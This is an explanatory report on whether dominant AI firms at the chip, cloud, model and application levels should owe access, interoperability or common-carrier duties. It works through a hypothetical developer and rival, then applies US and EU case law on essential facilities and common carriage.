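# Access, interoperability and common-carrier duties for dominant AI firms: remedies short of breakup

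## What access duties are and which AI firms could owe them

An access duty is a legal obligation to supply, connect to or serve others on regulated terms. The firm that owes it keeps its property and business but loses some of its freedom to choose customers and set conditions. English courts imposed such a duty on innkeepers from at least the fourteenth century. Railways, telephone companies, pipelines and banks later came under versions of it. Sitaraman (2026) recounts in *AI as a Public Utility* that grain elevators, wharves and the blacksmiths who shod horses did too.

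Lawyers and economists debate whether the largest AI firms should owe similar duties. Supporters fear that a few companies control inputs that everyone else needs and will use that control to decide who succeeds. Opponents answer that the constant threat of a better model deters any leading firm from abusing its position, and that regulation would only slow AI development. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted that intelligence will become a utility like electricity or water. The law imposes obligations on utilities, and the dispute is over which obligations, if any, would suit AI.

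### Five levels of supply

Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, divide the industry into four layers, from bottom to top: chips, cloud computing, foundation models and applications. Each layer generally depends on the ones below it. The phones, messaging services and search engines through which most people reach applications form a fifth layer that matters for access duties.

Developers train and run AI models on specialised processors that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The industry calls these chips and the data-centre capacity around them compute. Nvidia is the largest designer, with about three-fifths of AI computing power according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). The other large designers that the research group Epoch AI tracks are Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Rivalry in design is growing. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC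 state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that every major cloud company now designs its own AI chips, and Martindale's *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (2026) reports that the model developer Anthropic is co-designing chips too. But a single company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all of these chips, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains. A duty on Nvidia to sell fairly would therefore change who gets the scarce chips but not increase the supply.

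Most developers rent at least part of their compute from cloud companies. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google led the cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, with Oracle and Alibaba well behind. Anthropic and SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI earlier in the year, entered the top ten for the first time. These figures cover all cloud infrastructure, including ordinary business computing, so they are only a rough guide to who controls AI compute. Epoch AI counts the chips themselves, and by that measure Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned well over half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

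A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many uses. The most capable at any given time are called frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leading suppliers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record in November 2026 on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities.

There are two main ways to build on such a model, and they give its developer very different degrees of control. Most leading models are available only through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends requests to the developer's servers and receives answers, but the customer never holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. The developer can slow this access, change its price or cut it off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights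 and run them on their own or rented machines. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Meta all publish models of this type, and OpenAI has released some too. The developer cannot switch off a downloaded copy, though it may keep some control through the licence. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Meta requires heavy users of its Llama models to sign agreements.

Applications are the products people use. Model developers own several of the best known, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, and Microsoft sells its Copilot assistants. Thousands of independent products run on another company's model, such as the programming tool Cursor and the legal assistant Harvey. Ramzanali and Rajan report that about half the companies in two recent intakes of Y Combinator, a large American investor in startups, were building AI applications, most of them on foundation models.

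The last level consists of the products that people use directly. Apple and Google supply the leading smartphone operating systems, Google runs the dominant search engine, and Meta owns WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger. Google now puts answers from its Gemini model above its search results, and Meta has built its own assistant into its messaging services. A rival assistant with an excellent model may still struggle to find users if it cannot work properly inside these products.

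Google is active at all five levels. Epoch AI finds that Google held more AI compute than any other firm at the end of 2025, largely because of chips it designed itself. Amazon and Microsoft each design chips, rent out computing, offer models and sell applications. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Both have also invested in Anthropic, as have Amazon and Google. Anthropic rents computing from companies that own part of it and sell competing models.

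### How a supplier can gain by shutting out its customers

A firm has market power when it can raise its price or lower its quality without losing so much business that the change becomes unprofitable. Market power over an input matters most when the firm also competes with the input's buyers.

Suppose a company, Alder, sells access to a foundation model and also sells its own software for drafting contracts. A smaller company, Birch, sells competing software that runs on Alder's model. Customers pay either firm $100 a month. Running the model for one customer costs Alder $10 a month, and Alder charges Birch $40 for it. Each firm's other costs are $30 per customer. Birch then earns $30 a month on each of its customers. Alder earns $30 from selling model access for each customer Birch serves, but $60 on each customer Alder serves directly.

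Alder wants Birch's customers for itself and has several ways to get them. It can refuse to supply Birch. Alder would then gain an extra $30 a month from each customer who moves to it and lose the $30 it used to earn from Birch on each customer who goes elsewhere, so refusing is profitable if more than half of them move to Alder. Alder can also give its own software each new version of the model three months before Birch gets it. Or it can raise the price of access to $75, so that Birch would then spend $105 to earn $100. Alder's own software would also lose money at that price, but it pays only the $10 that the model costs to run. Raising the price in this way is called a margin squeeze. All these tactics are forms of foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out of a market by denying or degrading what they need.

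A well-known objection, which economists associate with the Chicago school, is that if Birch has nowhere else to go, Alder can charge it $70 for access. Birch then breaks even, and Alder earns $60 on every customer no matter whose software the customer uses. Driving Birch out would gain Alder nothing and would lose it any customers who like only Birch's product. On this view, a company with a monopoly over an input usually wants the firms that buy it to thrive.

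The objection is a good one, but it holds only if Alder can collect the whole $60 through the access price. An earlier contract or a price cap may prevent that, or Alder may not know how much Birch can pay. Alder also has a reason to stop Birch growing, even at some cost today, if Birch might use its customers and revenue to develop its own model. The economists Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman made a related argument about tying, which means selling one product only to buyers who take another. Ramzanali and Rajan cite their finding that tying is especially harmful where innovation is fast and products are short-lived, which describes AI fairly well.

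The effect of Alder's refusal also depends on how easily Birch can change supplier. If an equally good model is available at the same price and Birch can switch over a weekend, the refusal only shifts revenue from Alder to a competitor. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, expect switching to become harder as models adapt to particular developers and their users. In the best-known real dispute, Anthropic cut the programming tool Windsurf's access to Claude in 2025, but Windsurf could and did offer other models.

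Self-preferencing, a broader idea than foreclosure, means that a firm treats its own product better than a competitor's on a platform or in a market it controls. In 2021 the General Court of the European Union found that Google had done this in search by showing results from rival price-comparison services less favourably than its own. The preferred product need not belong to the firm. OpenAI's startup fund invested in Harvey, which uses OpenAI's models, and Ramzanali and Rajan argue that OpenAI therefore has a reason to favour Harvey over other legal startups. They offer no evidence that OpenAI has acted on this incentive.

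A supplier can have legitimate reasons to refuse access or favor its own products. It may turn away criminals, slow down a customer that is flooding its servers, or build two of its own products to work well together because users want that. Distinguishing these cases from Alder's is much of the difficulty in designing an access duty.

### The family of duties

Lawmakers and courts have developed several kinds of access duty, mostly for different industries and at different times. These duties differ in who can claim access and how closely the price is supervised.

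| Duty | Who can claim it | What the firm must supply | On what terms | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential-facilities supply | A rival that needs an input and cannot reasonably duplicate it | The input itself, such as use of a port or a network | Reasonable terms, settled case by case | Courts and competition authorities, usually after a refusal |
| Common carriage | Anyone who asks for the service and can pay | The service that the firm offers to the public | Reasonable rates, without unreasonable discrimination | A sector regulator; in older law, the courts |
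| Wholesale access (unbundling) | Rivals that sell to the same end customers | Parts of a network, such as the telephone line into a home | Usually a regulated price, often based on cost | A sector regulator |
| FRAND licensing | Firms whose products must follow a technical standard | A licence to the patents that the standard requires | Fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, which the parties negotiate | Mostly courts, in contract and patent cases; sometimes competition authorities |
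| Interoperability | Makers of products that run on a platform (vertical) or of rival services (horizontal) | Working connections and the technical information behind them | Varies: sometimes free, sometimes for a reasonable fee | Competition authorities or a regulator of digital markets |

Essential-facilities supply is the narrowest of these duties because the claimant must first convince a court or authority that it has no realistic alternative. Common-carrier duties depend on the nature of the business, and customers can benefit even if they do not compete with the firm. Several of the duties ban discrimination. When that ban stands alone, it is a neutrality rule, which requires the firm to treat similarly situated customers and its own products alike. Ramzanali and Rajan propose such a rule for foundation models, covering price, speed and quality of service, with exceptions for security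 risks and unlawful use.

American law never had a mechanical test for which businesses to treat as utilities, so it offers none for deciding which AI firms could owe duties like these. Sitaraman compares the method to spotting a family resemblance and lists some common features: these businesses tend to supply inputs to many other activities, sell services rather than goods, and have features that limit competition, such as very large fixed costs or the expense of switching.

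Cloud computing and API access to leading models fit that description fairly well. Chips fit less neatly, since a buyer can keep or resell them, although Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) suggests non-discrimination rules for hardware as well. For phones and messaging services, interoperability is the natural duty, because a rival assistant usually needs a working connection to them more than it needs a supply of anything. Most claims for access will come from independent application makers. Open-weight publishers already provide most of that access for free.

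### Between a fine and a breakup

Competition lawyers distinguish conduct remedies, which govern how a firm behaves, from structural remedies, which change who owns what. Access duties are among the more demanding conduct remedies.

Milder conduct remedies could still leave Birch without a model. A disclosure rule would make Alder publish its prices and terms, a ban on particular conduct might forbid contracts that stop customers from using other models, and a fine would punish Alder for what it did to Birch last year. Stucke and Ezrachi doubt that fines, or cases that take years to litigate, can restore competition once a market has tipped towards one firm. An access duty goes further because it obliges Alder to keep supplying Birch, and somebody then has to decide what counts as the same service and what price is reasonable.

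Structural remedies remove Alder's motive to favour its own software. Under structural separation, Alder could not own both a model business and an application business, and a breakup would force it to sell one of them. The LPE Project, a network of scholars of law and political economy, has published a proposal to separate the levels of the AI industry this way. A stand-alone model company would have no drafting software to favour, and so no extra $30 to gain from Birch's customers. An access duty leaves that incentive in place but forbids Alder to act on it, so a regulator must watch for subtle evasions, such as slightly slower responses for Birch than for Alder's own product. The advantage of an access duty is that customers keep any benefits of having one firm design the model and the software together.

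Whether access duties are worthwhile for AI depends partly on when they begin. A duty could wait until a court finds an abuse, apply to firms that a regulator designates as powerful, or cover a whole line of business from the outset. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, favour rules set in advance because they consider the industry's basic structure stable, even though its products change quickly. Sceptics can point to the market for model access, where OpenAI was the clear leader at the end of 2023 and Anthropic had overtaken it by 2025. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of short monopolies may treat customers no better than one long one.

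Whether access duties reduce concentration depends on whether one looks at the market for applications or the market for models. A duty on Alder might produce dozens of firms selling competing drafting programs, all paying Alder for its model. Some might grow large enough to train their own models, but others might never try, because the law guaranteed them Alder's at a fair price. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that regulation can encourage innovation downstream, which may well be right, but the model market could still have very few sellers even if many firms sell applications.

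## Essential facilities: when a monopolist must supply a rival

American and European law normally let a firm choose its customers, even if it is a monopolist turning away a rival. A refusal to deal is a decision not to supply a rival or customer, and an offer on unworkable terms counts as one. In the United States, an excluded rival usually sues under section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids a firm to "monopolize" a market. Holding a monopoly or charging a monopoly price is not an offence in itself. The rival must show both that the firm has a monopoly and that it won or kept it by anticompetitive conduct, and courts treat refusals to deal as anticompetitive only in exceptional cases.

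The essential facilities doctrine is the best-known attempt to define when a monopolist must supply a rival. It covers inputs that rivals need and cannot reasonably duplicate. Lower American courts developed the doctrine, mostly in disputes over physical networks. The Supreme Court has never adopted it, although some of its decisions support similar duties.

### Bridges, power lines and telephone wires

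*The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy* (Guggenberger, 2021) traces the doctrine to St. Louis, where a group of railroads had taken over two bridges and a ferry company, and with them every crossing of the Mississippi. No other railroad could enter the city without using the group's terminals. The government sued for a breakup, but in *Terminal Railroad* (1912) the Supreme Court instead ordered the group to let competitors use its facilities on fair terms. The Court left the railroads to negotiate those terms and kept a breakup as the fallback if they failed. The decision is weaker support for imposing such a duty on a single firm, because the defendants had combined, and antitrust law is harder on agreements between competitors than on the acts of one company.

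*Otter Tail* (1973) involved a single company, Otter Tail Power, which sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas under franchises lasting ten to twenty years. When the franchises in Elbow Lake and Hankinson expired, residents voted to run their own distribution systems. Other suppliers would sell the towns wholesale power, but only Otter Tail's lines could deliver it. Otter Tail refused to carry that power or to sell the towns its own. Elbow Lake built a generating plant, while Hankinson gave up and renewed the franchise. Justice Douglas, writing for a 4–3 majority, held that the company had unlawfully used its monopoly "to foreclose competition or gain a competitive advantage, or to destroy a competitor". The Court upheld an order requiring Otter Tail to sell and carry power. The dissenters argued that Congress had considered requiring power companies to carry electricity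 for anyone who asked, decided against it, and left such questions to the Federal Power Commission.

The fullest statement of the doctrine comes from a dispute between MCI and AT&T over telephone connections. In the early 1970s MCI was building chains of microwave towers between cities to sell long-distance lines to businesses. Its signals had to reach customers' offices through local wires owned by AT&T, which also sold long-distance service. AT&T connected MCI for simple lines between two fixed points but refused the connections through its switches that other services needed. In April 1974, a day after an appeal court lifted an order against it, AT&T told its local companies to disconnect MCI's customers at 24 hours' notice. A jury later awarded MCI $600 million, which the trial court tripled, as antitrust law requires.

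On appeal, Judge Cudahy (1983), in *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co*, explained that a monopolist with a bottleneck "can extend monopoly power from one stage of production to another". He listed four elements that a plaintiff has to prove:

1. "control of the essential facility by a monopolist". AT&T had complete control of the local wires that MCI needed.
2. "a competitor's inability practically or reasonably to duplicate the essential facility". A second local network would have meant millions of miles of extra cable. It made no economic sense, and regulators would not have permitted it.
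3. "the denial of the use of the facility to a competitor". AT&T agreed that it had refused the connections but argued that the regulator had never authorised MCI to have them.
4. "the feasibility of providing the facility". AT&T gave no legitimate technical or business reason for refusing.

MCI won on this point, although the court ordered a new trial on damages. Guggenberger notes that the same court later read the feasibility element to cover every legitimate business justification for a refusal. None of the four elements concerns the monopolist's earlier dealings with the rival or whether the monopolist lost money by refusing, though both became central within two decades.

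### How the Supreme Court narrowed the duty

*Aspen Skiing* (1985) helped narrow the law even though the excluded firm won. One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. In almost every season since 1962, the mountains' owners had sold a joint six-day ticket and divided the revenue according to use. In 1978 the larger company offered to continue only if Highlands took a fixed 12.5%, well below its usual share. When Highlands refused and tried to put together its own package, the larger company would not sell it lift tickets even at the full retail price. One of the larger company's officials explained, "We will not support our competition." Highlands' share of skiing in Aspen fell from 20.5% to 11% in four years.

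Justice Stevens upheld the jury's verdict for Highlands without deciding whether the joint ticket was an essential facility. He relied on the larger company's decision to end an arrangement that began among independent competitors and had lasted for years. The company had also turned away customers who would have paid full price, and it could not give a convincing business reason for doing so. A jury could infer that it was giving up money in the short run to weaken a rival in the long run.

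Nineteen years later, in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (*Trinko*, 2004), the U.S. Supreme Court used this reasoning to limit a monopolist's duty to supply rivals. Congress had required local telephone companies in 1996 to rent parts of their networks to new competitors. Verizon left many of its competitors' orders unfilled in New York, and regulators made it pay $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. A law firm that bought its telephone service from one of them, AT&T, then sued Verizon for monopolisation. Justice Scalia wrote for the Court that the law firm had no antitrust claim.

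Scalia placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability and found that Verizon fell outside it. Verizon had never dealt with these rivals voluntarily, so its past conduct was no evidence of its motives. The ski company had refused to sell to its rival even at its own retail price, whereas Verizon was unsurprisingly reluctant to sell at a regulated, cost-based price. The ski company already sold lift tickets to the public and Otter Tail already carried power for other customers, but Verizon would have had to create a new service for its rivals alone. The Court saw no need to recognise or repudiate the essential facilities doctrine, because a regulator could already compel access.

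*Trinko* overruled none of the earlier cases, but Hovenkamp (2022), in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech*, finds that most federal appeal courts responded to it with proof requirements so strict that plaintiffs can hardly ever win. Today, a rival that could satisfy all four *MCI* elements might still lose because the monopolist had never done business with it.

### The European line

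European competition law forbids dominant firms from abusing their position. Its default on supplying rivals is much the same as America's. McDermott's *Game-Changing Ruling in Google Antitrust Battle* reports that Advocate General Medina, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, confirmed in 2024 that a dominant firm is in principle free to keep to itself what it developed for its own needs.

The leading exception comes from *Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner published a small Austrian daily newspaper and wanted a much larger publisher, Mediaprint, to deliver it for a fee through the country's only nationwide home-delivery scheme. The Court of Justice held that refusing such access is abusive only if three conditions are all met. The refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition from the firm requesting access, it must have no objective justification, and the service must be indispensable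 to that firm's business, meaning that no actual or potential substitute exists.

Bronner failed to show that Mediaprint's delivery scheme was indispensable. He could use the post, shops and kiosks instead, and it wasn't enough that his own delivery scheme would lose money at his small circulation. He had to show that a second scheme would be uneconomic even for a publisher with sales like Mediaprint's. A small rival therefore can't establish indispensability just by showing that it lacks money, which matters for any startup that wants access to a large company's AI model.

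Where the input is intellectual property, the Court has added the condition that the refusal must prevent a new product for which consumers have a potential demand. In *Magill* (1995), broadcasters in Ireland and Britain used copyright in their programme listings to block a weekly guide covering all their channels, although none of them published such a guide. In *IMS Health* (2004), a company held copyright in a map that divided Germany into 1,860 areas for reporting medicine sales, and a competitor wanted to use the same divisions. The Court held that refusing a licence is abusive if it prevents such a new product, lacks justification and excludes all competition in a secondary market. A competitor that only wants to copy what the owner already sells does not meet the new-product condition.

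The Court of Justice of the European Union made a large exception to the indispensability condition in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), usually known as *Android Auto*. In 2018 the energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an Italian app that helps drivers find and reserve charging points. Enel asked Google to make it work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google had templates only for media and messaging apps, and it refused. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million. JuicePass could plainly exist without Android Auto, so Google had a good defence under *Bronner*.

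The Court held that access need not be indispensable when a dominant firm has built a platform "with a view to enabling third-party undertakings to use it" and access would make the app more attractive to consumers. The indispensability requirement protects a firm's property, freedom of contract and incentive to invest, but in the Court's view none of these justifies it once the firm has chosen to build for outsiders. A refusal can still be lawful if no suitable template exists and making one would be technically impossible or would endanger the platform's security or integrity. Otherwise the firm must develop the template within a reasonable time and may charge an appropriate fee. An Italian appeal court has since confirmed the authority's decision, according to Conventus Law's *Italy the administrative court of appeal has confirmed the AGCM's decision*.

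US and EU law now differ widely on whether a dominant firm must design new systems for rivals. Scalia treated the need to design them as a reason not to impose a duty to supply, while the Court of Justice included that work in the duty.

### Three objections to forced supply

The most important objection is that forced sharing discourages investment. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that a firm has less reason to build an advantage it must share, and its rivals have less reason to build their own. Suppose Alder, the model developer from the earlier example, expects to earn $700 million from a few months of exclusive use of a new model. It may well spend $500 million to build it. If it had to share the model from the first day and expected to earn only $400 million, it would not build it, and Birch, its smaller competitor in drafting software, would have no new model to request access to.

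Hovenkamp accepts this argument for some refusals but not for others. Suppose a company owns the only satellites that can deliver fast internet to rural homes, and other firms want to use them to sell internet access. A duty to let them would destroy the monopoly whose profits paid for the satellites, so Hovenkamp would not apply antitrust law unless patent law, regulation or some other law already denied the company the right to exclude. He calls this a primary refusal. But the company might also sell internet telephone calls and block every competing call service on its network. This is a secondary refusal, because the exclusion occurs in a neighbouring market. A duty to carry the other call services leaves the monopoly over satellite internet intact. Hovenkamp would treat such cases like tying, with liability only if the plaintiff shows appreciable foreclosure in the neighbouring market.

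Alder's refusal to supply Birch is secondary in this sense, which considerably weakens the investment objection but doesn't eliminate it. How much Alder loses depends on the price. At $70 per customer, where Birch only breaks even, the duty costs Alder almost nothing. If a court sets the price at $15, Alder gives up most of what the model could earn. Guggenberger separately criticizes Chicago-school scholars for caring almost solely about rewarding innovation by incumbents and neglecting competition in adjacent and future markets. This seems fair as far as it goes, since Birch might innovate too. Whether the duty discourages more innovation by Alder than it encourages by rivals is an empirical question, and evidence from telephone networks bears on it.

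The pricing objection is harder to answer. In *Trinko* the Court warned that forced sharing would turn judges into "central planners" who fix prices, quantities and other terms. It adopted the antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda's rule that a court should not impose a duty to deal "that it cannot explain or adequately and reasonably supervise". Areeda thought antitrust law should leave a problem alone if solving it required the day-to-day controls of a regulator. Access to an AI model would require many such controls. A judge who ordered Alder to supply Birch might have to set the price, the response speed, the usage limits and the date Birch gets each new version, and then revisit those terms a few months later.

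Guggenberger thinks these worries are exaggerated and faults critics for ignoring the alternatives. The older cases give him some support. In St. Louis, the railroads worked out the price under threat of a breakup. In *Otter Tail*, the courts left future disputes over terms to the Federal Power Commission. In *Aspen Skiing*, the larger company already had a retail price, and the trial court ordered it to offer a joint ticket much like one it accepted at another resort. Hovenkamp adds that the worst problems arise in primary cases, where a court must balance competition against investment. He concedes that secondary refusals are harder to remedy than ordinary tying but thinks the difficulties are rarely prohibitive.

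These replies work best when the monopolist already sells the same thing to someone else. If Alder sells model access to a hundred firms at $40, a judge can order it to sell to Birch at $40 without having to work out the right price. If Alder has never sold access to anyone, the judge has no existing price to use. Areeda's rule then supports having a regulator more than it supports doing nothing, because the problem is that a generalist court would have to run an industry.

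The remaining worry is that rivals that must negotiate with each other may end up fixing prices. The *Trinko* opinion calls such collusion "the supreme evil of antitrust". In 1975, Colorado's attorney general accused the two Aspen ski companies of using talks about their joint ticket to fix prices. A settlement let them keep the ticket on the simple condition that each set its own prices before the talks began.

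Hovenkamp's distinction also helps here. Alder and Birch would discuss the price of an input, as any supplier and customer do, but need not discuss what either charges for drafting software. Competing AI firms already make such deals voluntarily, as Anthropic does when it rents computing. A published price list would leave Alder and Birch even less to discuss. Still, a high access price can weaken competition without any secret agreement. If Birch pays $70 for access and has $30 of other costs, it cannot charge less than $100 without losing money, so Alder has little reason to charge less either. This objection is the weakest of the three, and it bears more on how to design a duty than on whether to have one.

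### A six-month lead

Suppose in January Alder finishes a model that can read a company's entire archive of contracts and reliably find every clause that conflicts with another. No other model can do this, and Alder's competitors will need until July to match it. Alder offers the feature only in its own software. Birch starts to lose customers and asks to buy access.

Three of the *MCI* elements are only moderately hard for Birch to prove. Alder has plainly refused to give Birch access to the model. Alder could probably provide it, since it already runs the model for its own customers, unless it is short of computing capacity. Monopoly control is less certain. Only Alder has the capability, but it would argue that Birch's customers can still pay lawyers to check their contracts, and American courts usually look for monopoly power that lasts.

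The case depends on whether other developers can duplicate Alder's model. Nobody can in February, so a judge who looks only at that month should find for Birch, but over the whole year several developers will have duplicated it before the trial starts. The longer view fits the precedents better, because AT&T's local wires were a natural monopoly that no sensible competitor would have rebuilt, whereas Alder has a head start. If Alder's lead were five years instead of six months, Birch would have a strong case on this element. Even then, Birch would have to overcome *Trinko*, because Alder had never sold the model to anyone. Whether real frontier models are this easy to match is a separate and disputed question.

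The *Bronner* conditions lead to the same result more quickly. Access is not indispensable if a potential substitute exists, and the models due in July are potential substitutes. Birch's inability to afford to train its own model does not matter, because the test is whether a firm of Alder's size could afford it. Birch would also have to show that it faced elimination from the market, which is difficult if many customers still want ordinary drafting software. If Birch asked for a copy of the model's weights instead of access through an API, Alder could invoke its intellectual property. Birch would then have to offer a new product, and software that did the same job as Alder's would not qualify.

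Now suppose Alder sold the model to everyone from January and cut off only Birch in March. Birch's position improves under both systems. In the United States, the facts begin to resemble *Aspen Skiing* and *Otter Tail* because Alder has ended a voluntary arrangement, still sells the same service to others, and has a price that a court can copy. The outcome would then probably depend on why Alder cut Birch off. Alder would have a legitimate reason if Birch had broken its contract or used the model for fraud. If Alder turned down full payment without any reason, a jury could infer that it meant to harm a rival.

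Looking for a short-run sacrifice, however, oddly gives a rival a better legal case when the refusal was less profitable for the monopolist. On the earlier figures, cutting Birch off costs Alder money unless more than half of Birch's customers move to Alder. If Birch has 100 customers and 40 move, Alder sacrifices $600 a month. If 70 move, Alder gains $1,200 a month and has sacrificed nothing. Birch loses all its customers either way, but it has the better case if only 40 move to Alder. Hovenkamp finds a similar pattern in the law generally, that the refusals most likely to exclude rivals are also the least likely to satisfy the courts' proof requirements.

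In Europe, the earlier sales may remove the indispensability condition. Vandenborre, Frese and colleagues (2025), in *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms*, read *Android Auto* to mean that a dominant firm probably breaks the law if it opens an asset to third parties and later hinders access for particular ones. A model sold through an API seems built for outsiders to use. But the judgment concerned the interoperability of apps with a platform, so applying it to model access would extend it. Birch would also have to prove that Alder was dominant, and a six-month lead is weak evidence of that. Windsurf, for instance, still had other models to offer after Anthropic cut it off.

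These rules are harsher on a developer that opens its model and later closes it than on one that never opens it. A cautious developer might therefore keep its best models for its own products from the start. That would work against the law's aim of promoting access, though the effect should be modest where selling access is very profitable.

Birch's more immediate problem is that an ordinary lawsuit will rarely win access to a model while the model is still worth having. MCI filed its suit in March 1974 and was still waiting for a new trial on damages in 1983. JuicePass appeared in 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2025. Alder's lead would be over long before such a judgment. The threat of triple damages might still deter Alder, and an authority can act faster with an interim order, as Italy's did in 2025 over rival AI assistants on WhatsApp.

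Hovenkamp and Guggenberger wrote before ChatGPT appeared and were thinking mainly of app stores, online marketplaces and social networks. The proposals for AI from Narechania and Sitaraman and from Ramzanali and Rajan rely on rules set in advance instead. Hovenkamp's distinction between primary and secondary refusals is also hard to apply to general-purpose models, because one API serves many markets. Birch wants to sell contract software, so refusing to supply it would be a secondary refusal. Refusing a rival developer that wants Alder's answers as training data for a competing model would be a primary one. A company that wants to build a general chatbot on Alder's model and compete with Alder's own falls in between. All three would send similar requests to the same servers.

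A court could deal with this by ordering Alder to serve Birch while allowing a contract term that forbids customers from training competing models on Alder's output. That would protect Alder's reason to invest, but it would also make it harder for Birch to stop depending on Alder.

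## Common carriage: serving all comers without unreasonable discrimination

If Alder were a common carrier, required to serve all comers on reasonable terms, Birch could ask for access without proving that Alder's model was impossible to duplicate. Alder would owe this duty to all its customers, including those that competed with it.

### From ferries to telephones

English law long placed special duties on innkeepers, ferrymen, carriers of goods and others who served the public. Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century chief justice, wrote that a man could run a ferry for his own family as he pleased, but if he carried everyone who came that way, he had to turn up at the proper times, keep his boat in order and take only a reasonable toll. Hale's rule for wharves depended more on monopoly. The owner of an ordinary wharf could charge whatever his customers would agree to, but the owner of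 the only wharf in a port had to keep his charges moderate.

The U.S. Supreme Court drew on both ideas in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), which Justia reproduces. Nine firms controlled Chicago's fourteen grain elevators, the huge warehouses through which seven or eight western states sent their grain east, and the firms agreed on prices every year. Illinois capped the storage charge at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days, and fined one firm, Munn & Scott, $100 for charging more and operating without a licence. Chief Justice Waite upheld the law. He thought the elevators might be a "virtual" monopoly, but he also compared their owners to innkeepers, bakers and cab drivers, who usually had many competitors. He held that the law applied even though Munn & Scott had built their elevator before it was passed, and that an owner could escape regulation only by ending the public use. Justice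 Field dissented, warning that this principle left every business at the mercy of the legislature.

Congress applied similar duties to railroads ten years later. According to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*, railroads competed on long routes but not on short ones, and they gave large shippers rebates that farmers could not get. The Act required "reasonable and just" charges and barred railroads from charging one customer more than another for a like service under "substantially similar circumstances and conditions". Railroads had to post their rates in every station, charge exactly those rates and give ten days' notice of any increase. The posted rates let a farmer see whether he was paying more than the official price. According to the National Archives, the law was not very effective in practice, partly because it was hard to determine which rates were discriminatory.

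The Communications Act of 1934 covers telephones and telegraphs. Section 201 requires carriers to provide service "upon reasonable request" (Counsel Stack, *Service and charges*). Section 202 forbids "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" in charges, facilities or services for "like communication service" (govinfo, *Title 47*), and section 203 requires carriers to publish price schedules.

Common carriage has five main elements. The business must hold itself out to the public, which means offering its service to anyone instead of choosing customers one by one. It must then serve everyone who makes a reasonable request and can pay, charge reasonable rates, avoid unreasonable discrimination and publish its terms.

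### A duty to customers

The 1887 Act required railroads to exchange traffic with connecting lines, but it specified that no railroad had to share its tracks or terminals with a competitor. The Supreme Court ordered that kind of sharing under antitrust law twenty-five years later, in *Terminal Railroad*. If carriage rules applied to AI, Birch could claim API access because it wants to buy what Alder already sells to the public. A hospital could also claim access, even though it does not compete in the industry and so would have no case under *MCI*, but a competing model developer could not demand Alder's weights.

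A customer's alternatives also matter less under a carriage duty than under *Bronner*. Windsurf had other models to offer when Anthropic cut it off, so its claim would probably have failed under *Bronner*. Under a carriage duty, Anthropic would still have had to justify treating Windsurf differently from its other customers.

One reason to impose such a duty even on firms with competitors is that customers cannot always shop around easily, as when a traveller reaches an inn at midnight. Sitaraman calls the inn's position a functional monopoly, a term he also uses for firms whose customers would find it expensive to leave. But a duty that requires no proof of monopoly can apply to firms with no power to abuse. A developer with 2% of the market would owe the same duty as Alder unless lawmakers added a size threshold.

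### Which AI services resemble a utility

Sitaraman's family-resemblance test for networks, platforms and utilities starts with whether people use the service as a means to other ends. API access to a model clearly meets this criterion, since hardly anyone wants it for its own sake. Chatbots meet it less clearly because some people use them for work and others for company. *Access to Generative AI* (Chen 2026) considers a related test, under which access to a technology becomes a right once people who lack it cannot take a meaningful part in society. Most people can probably still do so without AI, though programmers may soon be unable to.

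The next mark is that the business sells a service, which customers cannot trade. Another customer's answers wouldn't help Birch, which needs answers to its own questions, and Alder's contract can forbid customers to resell access. An open-weight model is more like a good, since anyone can copy it.

Sitaraman also looks for features that limit competition, and here the results are mixed:

- **Natural monopoly or oligopoly.** One or a few firms may be able to serve the whole market most cheaply. Training a frontier model is a huge one-off cost, which favours having few developers, but every answer also uses computing, and at least three companies compete at the frontier. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) reports that closed models take about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. These are the combined shares of several rival firms, so they do not show that any one of them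 has a monopoly. Cloud computing has a stronger claim. Brookings puts three companies' share at roughly two-thirds, and Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* notes that a single very large data centre can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.
- **Network effects.** A telephone becomes more useful as more people own one. A model gains little directly from having more users, although their data may help to improve it.
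- **Switching costs.** Brookings reports that hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed how they connected to GPT-3.5. Windsurf's experience suggests that switching is sometimes easier.
- **Interconnection.** Postal services must exchange mail to reach each other's customers. Model developers have no comparable need to connect with each other.

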